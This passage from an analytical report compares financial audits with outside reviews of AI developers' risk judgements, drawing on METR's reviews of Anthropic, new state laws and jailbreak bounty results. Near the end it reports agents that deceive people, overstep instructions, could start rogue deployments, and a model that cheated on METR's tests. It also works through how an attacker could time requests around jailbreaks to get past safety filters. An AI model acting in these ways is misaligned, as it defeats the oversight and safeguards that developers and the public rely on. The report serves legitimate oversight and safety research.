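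Auditors may also prevent errors without proposing any adjustment. A finance director who expects questions about the 4% is less likely to propose 3%. This effect is very hard to measure because nobody can observe the figure management would have chosen without an audit.

Some findings may reflect poor records more than poor work. IRBA reported that auditors often learn a great deal from discussions and analysis but fail to write it down clearly, or scatter it across the file. This is still a failure, because auditing standards require auditors to record their evidence and reasoning. Inspectors see only the file, so they can't easily distinguish an auditor who questioned the 4% thoroughly from one who only claims to have done so.

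IFIAR reports that 35 of its member regulators track how often a finding turns out to involve materially wrong accounts. A combined figure would be useful, but IFIAR does not publish one. Countries differ in how they correct accounts, and many audit regulators have no authority to decide whether a company's accounts are misstated.

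## What judgements do AI developers make about risk, and who checks them now?

Before an AI developer releases a model, it has to judge whether people could use the model to cause serious harm, and whether the model could cause harm by itself. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, publish safety frameworks, which are rules for making these judgements. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks typically describe dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and the safeguards that a model with those capabilities requires.

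A developer makes two judgements when applying a framework. The first, a capability determination, is whether a model has reached one of the thresholds. If it has, the developer makes a safeguard-sufficiency judgement about whether its protections reduce the risk enough to use or release the model.

### One release, two judgements

Anthropic made both judgements for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. It explained the first in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes on a new model's tests and risks. One threshold in Anthropic's framework at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model that could do this might speed up AI development so much that the company's precautions could not keep up.

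Anthropic had automated tests for this capability, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that they could no longer show it was below the threshold. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better software around it. Anthropic determined that the model had not reached the threshold.

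The employees knew both the model and the job, so their opinions were useful. But even if they had been a random sample of the staff, 16 answers of "no" would be consistent with about one employee in six thinking "yes". The survey also measured employees' beliefs about the model, which could all have been wrong.

For the safeguard-sufficiency judgement, Anthropic had to decide whether the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4.6 would hold up against people who kept trying to get round them. These classifiers are separate AI systems that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. They are an important part of ASL-3, the set of protections under which Anthropic released the model. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that its newest model at the time would substantially help people with basic scientific training make biological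 or chemical weapons.

Much of the evidence for classifiers of this kind comes from paying people to attack them. In an early trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, a single way of asking that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a lighter version and invited the public to attack it in February 2025. Within a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic improved the system afterwards, but the two results show how much the conclusion depends on the version tested and on the number and skill of the attackers.

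### Why these judgements resemble accounting estimates

Nobody can look up either answer. A test shows what a model did on one set of tasks, but the developer needs to know what it could do for any user who tries hard enough. The developer has to make assumptions to infer that from test results, as the manufacturer does when it estimates a 4% failure rate from past repairs.

The most important assumption usually concerns elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out the most a model can do. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. If elicitation was weak, the determination can still be wrong even when the test results accurately record what the model did.

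The developer also has a commercial interest in judging a model to be below the threshold, because it can then sell the model sooner and with fewer of the safeguards that cost money and annoy customers. The staff who make the judgement may be conscientious, but this interest can still bias them, just as a conscientious executive who has spent two years on a product may be too ready to believe that it rarely breaks.

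A capability determination is usually a yes or no rather than an amount of money. Some accounting estimates are similar. AS 2501 treats a company's decision to record no liability for a lawsuit as an accounting estimate, and a developer that places a model below a threshold is in effect recording that the model needs no further safeguards.

The main terms correspond as follows:

| Financial audit | AI development |
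|---|---|
| Management | The developer's executives and safety staff |
| Auditor | Outside reviewer |
| Accounting estimate | Capability determination or safeguard-sufficiency judgement |
| Data | Test results and records of attacks on the safeguards |
| Significant assumption | For example, that elicitation was strong enough |
| Estimation uncertainty | Doubt that remains about the model or the safeguards after good testing |
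| Management bias | A lean towards the answer that allows release |
| Retrospective review | Comparing past judgements with what users later managed to do |
| Financial reporting framework | **No counterpart.** Each developer writes its own safety framework |
| Materiality | **No counterpart.** Nobody has set the size of error that matters |

The two missing rows make a reviewer's conclusion much harder to state. An auditor can check the manufacturer's figure against accounting rules that the manufacturer did not write and that also bind its competitors, whereas an AI developer chooses its own thresholds and can revise them. The auditor can also say that a warranty liability is $160,000 too low and compare that with $500,000. A reviewer who thinks a developer has underestimated a model has no common unit for the size of the error.

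### Two questions for a reviewer

A reviewer may have to establish whether the developer followed its framework, or whether its judgement was reasonable. For example, a framework might require a developer to run five tests, survey its staff and obtain the chief executive's signature before it judges that a model is below a threshold. A developer that does all this has followed its framework, but its judgement may still be unreasonable, perhaps because the testers gave the model ten minutes for tasks that take an hour. If the developer skips the survey, it has broken its framework, though the other evidence may be strong enough to justify its conclusion.

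In a financial audit, checking whether a company followed the accounting rules largely means checking whether its estimates are reasonable, because an unreasonable estimate breaks them even if the company completed every form. Whether an AI developer's safety framework also requires reasonable judgements depends on what the developer wrote in it. If the framework only lists steps, a reviewer can confirm that the developer followed them and still learn little about the risk.

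### Reviews by invitation

Most outside review so far has depended on the developer's consent. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release under voluntary agreements. Private organisations have done similar work, including METR, a non-profit that has reviewed developers' risk reports.

However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes regular audits of the leading developers, reports that most third-party assessments use only public information and products that anyone can buy. When developers share confidential material, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. The developer can strongly influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what the reviewer publishes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an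 assessment left out a risk because the reviewer thought it minor or because the developer would not discuss it.

A company can negotiate its financial auditor's fee, but auditing standards determine what the auditor must examine. If management withholds records the auditor needs, the auditor can qualify the opinion or decline to give one, and investors will see that. An invited reviewer of an AI model who doesn't get enough evidence may have no comparable way to tell the public.

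### What the state laws require

Three American states have passed largely similar laws on frontier models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. The laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state.

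California and New York require a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess its risks and safeguards, but not to hire an outside auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) both found no equivalent of the Illinois audit in either state's law. Both laws therefore deal mainly with the first question, whether the developer follows its framework, and leave enforcement to state authorities.

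Illinois went further with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 and which requires a yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028. The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer still decides where its capability thresholds lie, but the Act requires its framework to describe its approach to ten subjects. These include how it sets and assesses those thresholds, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews whether the safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house.

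The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains these duties. One duty is to comply with the published framework, so the auditor must determine whether the developer did what it promised. The report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The Act does not require the auditor to give an opinion on whether a capability determination was reasonable.

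Two passages complicate that reading. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances". An auditor checking compliance with the whole section might therefore have to consider whether a statement such as "this model poses no serious weapons risk" was reasonable. Another section lets developers comply with a federal law instead, if that law requires independent audits of their "assessment of catastrophic risks" that are at least as strict as those in Illinois. This suggests that some legislators thought the Illinois audit would examine the assessments themselves. Auditors, regulators or courts will have to settle how far the audit examines them.

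The word "material" also has no numerical threshold. The Illinois General Assembly did set one for harm, defining a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. But that threshold doesn't help an auditor decide whether skipping one of five required tests is a material deviation.

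The Act requires the auditors to work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to a specific body of standards. The Act does not define the phrase, and no body comparable to the PCAOB writes standards for audits of frontier AI or inspects the auditors. An audit firm could borrow general principles from the financial standards, such as looking for contradictory evidence and never relying on questions alone, but those standards don't cover how much elicitation is enough.

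The Act probably gives auditors more access than most private contracts would. The auditor is entitled to all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may protect its secrets by restricting note-taking or requiring the auditor to read documents on site. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

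The rules on independence are shorter than those in financial auditing. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest, but the Act does not expressly bar a firm from auditing a framework it helped write. According to Levi and colleagues, a developer that fails to commission an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

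### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) made commitments to the federal government by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here refers broadly to AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the administration announced no way of enforcing them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

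The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies and the White House agreed a timetable. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has two deadlines:

| Deadline | What the company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | To set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
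| End of January 2027 | To put minimum standards for those controls into force and, if possible, convene independent board members to check compliance |

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they have to set the minimum standards for the controls. A financial auditor knows the accounting rules before starting work, but these auditors may have to agree the scope with the company before learning the criteria, or help to write the criteria and then judge the company against them. The timetable also sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

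Under the accord, auditors assess whether a developer's safety controls work. This comes closer to testing whether the developer's judgements are reasonable than anything the Illinois audit clearly requires, because a judgement that safeguards are sufficient depends on whether they work. But a control can work as designed and still be too weak. Classifiers that block 95% of dangerous requests may meet the company's own target, and an auditor could confirm that figure without asking whether letting the other 5% through is acceptable.

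Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Customers might also mistake a favourable report of narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter qualifications for assessors, but the gaps are real. The accounting profession filled similar gaps with detailed rules and, in the United States, with inspections by the PCAOB.

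### How much assurance a review gives

Readers of an AI audit will need to know how far to rely on it, and a word like "audited" could cover anything from a week with a public product to months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to make the difference visible:

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | The best current practice, proposed as the baseline for frontier AI |
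| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers a wider range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models or hope to, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. They also recommend that a public-interest body modelled on the PCAOB oversee the auditors, which would constrain their own organisations.

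The levels differ from the "reasonable assurance" of a financial audit, which is a single high standard for every listed company. An AAL-1 review falls short of that standard because reviewers don't have to test whether the company records they use are accurate and complete, as financial auditors do. AAL-4 is more ambitious than a financial audit, because reasonable assurance allows for the fact that even a good auditor can miss a fraud that executives have carefully concealed.

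Brundage and colleagues want auditors to address both of the reviewer's questions. An auditor would compare the company's practices with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice, and could choose the measures and criteria instead of accepting the company's. The comparison with best practice partly makes up for the lack of a common framework. If most developers give a model several hours for a difficult task, an auditor has grounds to object when a developer gives it ten minutes, even if that developer's own framework allows it.

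Neither the Illinois law nor the accord specifies an assurance level. The Illinois audit resembles AAL-2 in some ways, since the auditor sees confidential material and assesses the company's internal controls, but the law does not require the auditor to test the models. Under the accord, the level will depend on each company's contract with its auditor.

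## Can an outside reviewer test how a developer reached its judgement?

An outside reviewer can test a developer's reasoning much as an auditor tests the manufacturer's warranty calculation, as long as the developer shares its workings. METR, a non-profit, tested Anthropic's determination that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher this way. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (8 May 2026) accepted the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

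The determination was part of a larger judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. One is that AI models could automate scientific research and speed it up enough to upset the balance of power between countries or make AI itself advance dangerously fast. Anthropic rated this risk as very low.

### The method

Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research because it could not do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other scientific fields, so it inferred that the model was not close to automating those either.

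METR found that Anthropic gave no argument for treating AI research as the early indicator. METR thought the claim was probably correct but wanted evidence for it, such as comparisons between the model and human experts in several fields. METR did not investigate the claim in depth because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

The other gap was that AI research could speed up dangerously without being fully automated. If a model wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, AI could advance far faster than it does now. Anthropic's argument left this case out, just as the manufacturer's formula left out repeat repairs. A reviewer who checked only the inputs would have missed the omission.

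An auditor would also have asked why Anthropic changed its method. The designer of its automated test suite had set 0.6 as the score at which the company could no longer rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic published the score but based its determination mainly on the staff survey. There may be a good reason for the switch, since staff reported that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself, and short automated tests may not measure that. Still, the company moved from a measure that no longer supported the convenient conclusion to one that still did, and an auditor would want to see the reasons that people recorded at the time.

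The second change was that Anthropic included a wider range of staff in the survey to make it more representative, where earlier surveys had focused on the model's heaviest users. The new group reported smaller productivity gains than the heavy users had. But heavy users probably know best what a model can do with good instructions and tools, and METR was especially sceptical of opinions on that from people who had spent little time with the model. A reviewer would need to know how much of the difference came from the change of participants.

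### The data

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. The answers went through two stages before they became that sentence:

| Stage | Chance below 50% | Other answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After Anthropic contacted the five | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic reported them | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic had disclosed in the model's system card that five people first answered differently. It explained that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned only through private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". If so, the person's answer was missing rather than negative. METR (2026) graded the miscount as a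 significant issue in its original review.

METR was less critical of the follow-up itself. It noted that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct message than in a survey, but it found no sign of strong pressure here and called the issue minor. But it had seen only summaries of the messages.

An auditor would probably have been stricter, because the follow-up could correct errors in only one direction. Anthropic contacted the five people whose answers implied a higher risk but not the eleven whose answers implied a lower one. If any of the eleven had also misread the question, their answers would have stayed in the total. ISA 540 (Revised) forbids auditors from designing tests this way. Contacting all sixteen, or repeating the survey with a clearer question, would have removed the problem.

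METR also compared the survey's wording with its description in the Risk Report. The survey asked whether the model could replace a researcher within three months with "modest" improvements to the software around it. The Risk Report left out the word "modest", which made it seem that staff had ruled out more than they had. METR graded this as minor and expected Anthropic to correct it.

### The assumptions

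The survey could support Anthropic's conclusion only if it distinguished small probabilities from larger ones, and it did not. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have published the same sentence. The answers support the claim that nobody thought the model more likely than not to meet the threshold, but not a claim that the risk is very low, because they are consistent with any probability from 0% to just under 50%. METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people write in any percentage.

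Anthropic also had to assume that its staff could judge the model accurately. METR doubted this because its own randomised trials with programmers had shown how poorly people estimate the effect of AI on their work. The survey's 16 participants estimated that the model raised their productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%. Some of that spread must come from differences between their jobs, but it is very wide for one company and may also reflect poor estimates.

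The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the level of protections above ASL-3, and staff read in the opening line that the results would help to rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought both could nudge people towards understating the model's capabilities, and recommended neutral wording and a larger sample.

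### A correct conclusion with inadequate support

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied heavily on evidence from outside the Risk Report. It had measured the model's abilities itself. By May, the public had also been using Claude Opus 4.6 for months, with no credible reports that it had automated much of the work in any science relevant to the risk. Anthropic also privately supplied some evidence that helped, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR still needed the outside evidence to reach its conclusion.

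METR's grades partly hide this. It rates the developer's reasoning and presentation of evidence as "sufficient" or as having a "significant issue" or a "critical issue". A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the main conclusion, while a critical issue makes METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. METR gave no critical grades in this review. But it wrote that without the outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and, if the answers fell short, graded some issues as critical.

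The same survey could therefore receive a better or worse grade depending on what METR happened to know from other sources. A reader who looked only for critical issues would find none and might conclude that Anthropic's case was sound.

Auditors treat a misstated figure and a poor process as separate findings. If an auditor's own range supports management's figure, there is no misstatement, even if management reached the figure badly. The poor process still gives the auditor a reason to test next year's estimate more thoroughly.

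The distinction matters more for AI models than for warranties, because developers reuse their methods on stronger models. Suppose a developer's survey can't tell a 1% chance from a 40% chance. The survey does no harm while the true chance is 1%, but it will give the same reassuring result when a later model reaches 40%. Anthropic's other tests have a similar weakness. According to a news story that Webull (2026) carried, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report estimated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. The story said Anthropic had become less confident in that estimate because its most concrete tests had begun to miss improvements in its models.

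METR's outside evidence also arrived too late to inform the release. Months of uneventful public use are good evidence about the model in May, but nobody had that evidence when the model was released in February. An auditor would treat it as evidence from a later event. It is legitimate because the model had not changed in the meantime, but a developer can't plan on having it. If a model were dangerous, the harm would occur in the months after release.

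### The terms of the review

METR began its review on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential document. It contained an internal review of the Risk Report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI progress, the survey questions and details of the follow-ups. METR and Anthropic discussed the material in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. The original version deals with the Risk Report as it stood that day, and the updated one allows for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

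Publishing both versions lets readers see what changed, which investors can't do in financial auditing because they see only the corrected accounts. METR recommends that readers use the original review.

The two organisations had a mutual non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the reviews for sensitive information before publication. It removed nothing, and METR could have told readers if it had. But Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. In future reviews, METR wants developers to have the right only to remove sensitive passages.

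There is no sign that the veto softened this review, which is critical of Anthropic. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared. But a reviewer who knows the developer can block publication has a reason to soften its criticism. A listed company can replace its auditor, but it must publish the auditor's opinion with its accounts.

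Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can now demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. This makes commissioning reviews less dependent on Anthropic's executives. The Trust had not demanded a review by mid-August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

### Three reviews compared

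METR had already reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage, in which a model would use its access inside an organisation to do serious harm by its own actions.

| Review | Judgement by Anthropic | Did METR agree? | Was Anthropic's evidence enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Yes | Yes |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Yes | Partly; METR would have been less confident without weeks of public use |
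| May 2026 | Risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 is very low | Yes | No |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the widest range of techniques. METR interviewed key employees, read an unredacted version of the report and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about it. It also had Anthropic complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR's assessment depended on, though it could not publish the answers. Auditors collect a similar letter, in which management confirms what it has told them, but they can't use it as a substitute for other evidence.

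The October review also gives some idea of how much a developer fixes before publication. An earlier draft listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant. METR added some new issues between the two versions, so the drop is not an exact count of corrections.

In March, METR could also check five passages that Anthropic had redacted. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. Outsiders can't check this themselves. METR also learned privately that one of Anthropic's experiments had methodological flaws, which probably made the model look more capable than it was. The correction was reassuring about that experiment, but it made METR slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in the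 others, as an auditor would be after finding one wrong invoice in a sample.

METR criticised Anthropic's reliance on a small staff survey in this review too, two months before it examined the survey in detail. It did not think such a survey would reliably detect worrying new capabilities.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion all three times, which readers would see whether the risks were low or the reviewer was too lenient. The last column of the table is more informative because it shows that METR found Anthropic's evidence progressively weaker. One likely reason is that developers can easily show that a weak model lacks a dangerous ability, but find this harder as models improve.

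### Testing whether safeguards are sufficient

METR did not review the sections of the February Risk Report on chemical and biological weapons. In those sections, Anthropic judged whether its safeguards were sufficient and concluded that its ASL-3 protections made the risk of people using its models to produce known weapons of this kind "very low but not negligible". A reviewer could test that judgement by following the same steps.

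The developer's standard is vague. The ASL-3 protections had to make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its models, and Anthropic acknowledged in its May 2025 safeguards report that a precise target was difficult to set. But the company committed to one figure that resembles an accounting estimate. It expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

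The conclusion depends on three significant assumptions. The most basic is about how hard attackers try and how much help they need. Anthropic assumed that a non-expert would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, because making a biological weapon is a long process. The second is about the share of dangerous requests that the classifiers (filters) catch. Anthropic's main evidence for this is a scheme that pays outsiders up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Since May 2025 it has averaged more than 100 active participants a month, who attack the filters with eight harmful biology questions. The third is about how fast staff close a gap once they know about it.

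The company's record on these assumptions is mixed. By February 2026 it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025, which is better than it had estimated. But it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks it found privately.

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer imagines an attacker whose project lasts 100 days and who sends two dangerous requests a day, 200 in total. The filters block 95% of them on ordinary days. Twice during the project, somebody publishes a jailbreak that gets 80% of requests through, and staff take five days to fix each one. A jailbreak therefore works on ten of the 100 days, which is at the favourable end of Anthropic's estimate. The attacker gets useful answers to 5% of 180 requests and 80% of 20 requests, or 9 + 16 = 25. The developer believes an attacker would need at least 50 useful answers, so it judges the safeguards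 sufficient.

A reviewer can change each assumption to see how the result moves:

| Change to the developer's estimate | Useful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Filters block 90% of requests on ordinary days instead of 95% | 34 |
| Staff take ten days over each fix instead of five | 40 |
| The attacker sends four requests a day instead of two | 50 |
| The attacker saves all 200 requests for the ten days when a jailbreak works | 160 |

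The conclusion still holds if the filter misses twice as much and the response takes twice as long, because the two changes together give 48 answers, just under the limit. But the attacker passes the limit by saving 54 of the 200 requests for the days when a jailbreak works, instead of the 20 that an even spread would put there. The attacker needs patience and an internet search to do this, but no skill.

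The conclusion is therefore most sensitive to the assumption about whether attackers can ask most of their questions in advance. Anthropic expects that they can't, because new questions come up as a long project goes on. But it acknowledged having no confident view on whether somebody could get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out without further help. The company wrote that if this were possible, it would be less confident in its safeguards, though they would still reduce the risk. The limit of 50 answers is just as uncertain. If 20 were enough, the safeguards in the example would fail even if the reviewer changed nothing else.

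The reviewer should therefore do the most work on the assumptions about attackers, as the warranty auditor does on the failure rate. These assumptions also have the least data behind them. Filters can be tested with thousands of requests, and the company's records should show when staff learned of each jailbreak and when they fixed it. Evidence about attackers is much less direct, and has to come from sources such as experts, past cases, and trials in which novices attempt harmless versions of the task.

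A reviewer would also need to check the data on filters. Anthropic has changed its classifiers repeatedly, partly to make them cheaper to run, and tests significant changes with a dedicated bounty before adopting them. The reviewer could check that each version in use was tested, and ask who decides whether a change is significant. Anthropic has also put less effort into monitoring conversations after they take place, because it had not found the results useful enough. In 2025 it had described this monitoring as a possible way to discover which jailbreaks people were using. With less monitoring, the absence of known jailbreaks is weaker evidence.

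Developers' tests can also fall behind their models. MCNAIR published an outside review of Anthropic's determination on chemical and biological weapons for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and urged the company to develop new tests of whether a model could stand in for expert researchers. The newest automated test of this kind that its reviewers knew of came from a system card dated 28 May 2026.

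### What the developer does not show

A reviewer could have tested every assumption in the February safeguards case and still missed its largest error. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. In August, Anthropic disclosed that about 50,000 people had used these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reported. Many of the vendors that hired them did not screen well enough to stop even a low-skilled attacker.

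The February report listed three groups that could use the models without the filters: up to 10,000 users at a life sciences company, a few hundred others, and US government users with security clearances. The omitted group was about five times as large as the listed groups combined, not counting the government users.

Anthropic searched the affected conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, and it thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk. It still changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low". An auditor would not put this down to bad luck alone, because the gap already existed when Anthropic made its judgement and the company's own settings had caused it, so Anthropic could have known about it.

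To find an omission like this, a reviewer has to test for completeness, as the warranty auditor does with the workshop's job sheets. The reviewer could count all the conversations on the company's systems and compare the total with the number the filters had screened. The filters' logs would not have been enough, because the setting that switched off the blocking had also switched off the logging, but the raw transcripts still existed.

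That check requires access to the developer's systems, or at least to records it did not select for the review. METR worked from documents, samples of data, interviews and answers to its questions. Those were enough to find a miscounted answer in a survey of 16 people because Anthropic answered candidly. A developer that wanted to hide the answer could have left it out of the correspondence.

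## Can an outside reviewer form an independent estimate of capability or safeguard strength?

Outside reviewers can test a model or its safeguards themselves, much as an auditor can estimate the warranty cost independently. They then depend less on what the developer chose to write down. Several organisations already do this, but their errors tend to favour release, because a weak test makes a model look less capable than it is and a weak attack makes safeguards look stronger than they are.

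### Testing the internal models of four developers

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw reasoning, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. The companies also shared confidential information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them.

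METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether agents had the ability, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It judged ability using four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

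METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or appear to finish it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent doing something egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of bad behaviour, though its quality varied.

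METR concluded that in February and March 2026, agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become plausible within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The companies had no veto over the public report, although Anthropic had one in METR's review of its automated-research judgement. But they could redact their own confidential information, and any of them could have left the pilot without public notice before approving what METR could disclose. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected some decisions, such as how hard it pushed back on redactions.

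### Measuring capability in hours of human work

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. It describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages their successful times. It then gives the model six attempts at each task, around 1,000 runs in all. It fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human times and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

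The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, while the top of the auditor's warranty range was less than 1.5 times the bottom. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite contains few very long tasks and that the model could do most of the others. METR, where Cotra works, warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

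A confidence interval also covers less than an auditor's range, because it mainly reflects chance in which tasks and runs the testers had, while an auditor's range includes uncertainty about the assumptions as well. METR's time horizons, for example, assume that METR knows how long each task takes a person. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about these human times widened the intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

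Time-horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the curve relating task length to difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so a model can go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. METR (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in its own statistical model cut recent horizons by up to 20%.

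The trend is more robust than the individual figures. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% whatever the assumptions. That helps people who forecast AI progress, but a reviewer usually has to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

Cheating can make that harder still. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the tests or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

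| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, so its independent test did not settle whether the model had reached OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR still concluded that the model had not, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

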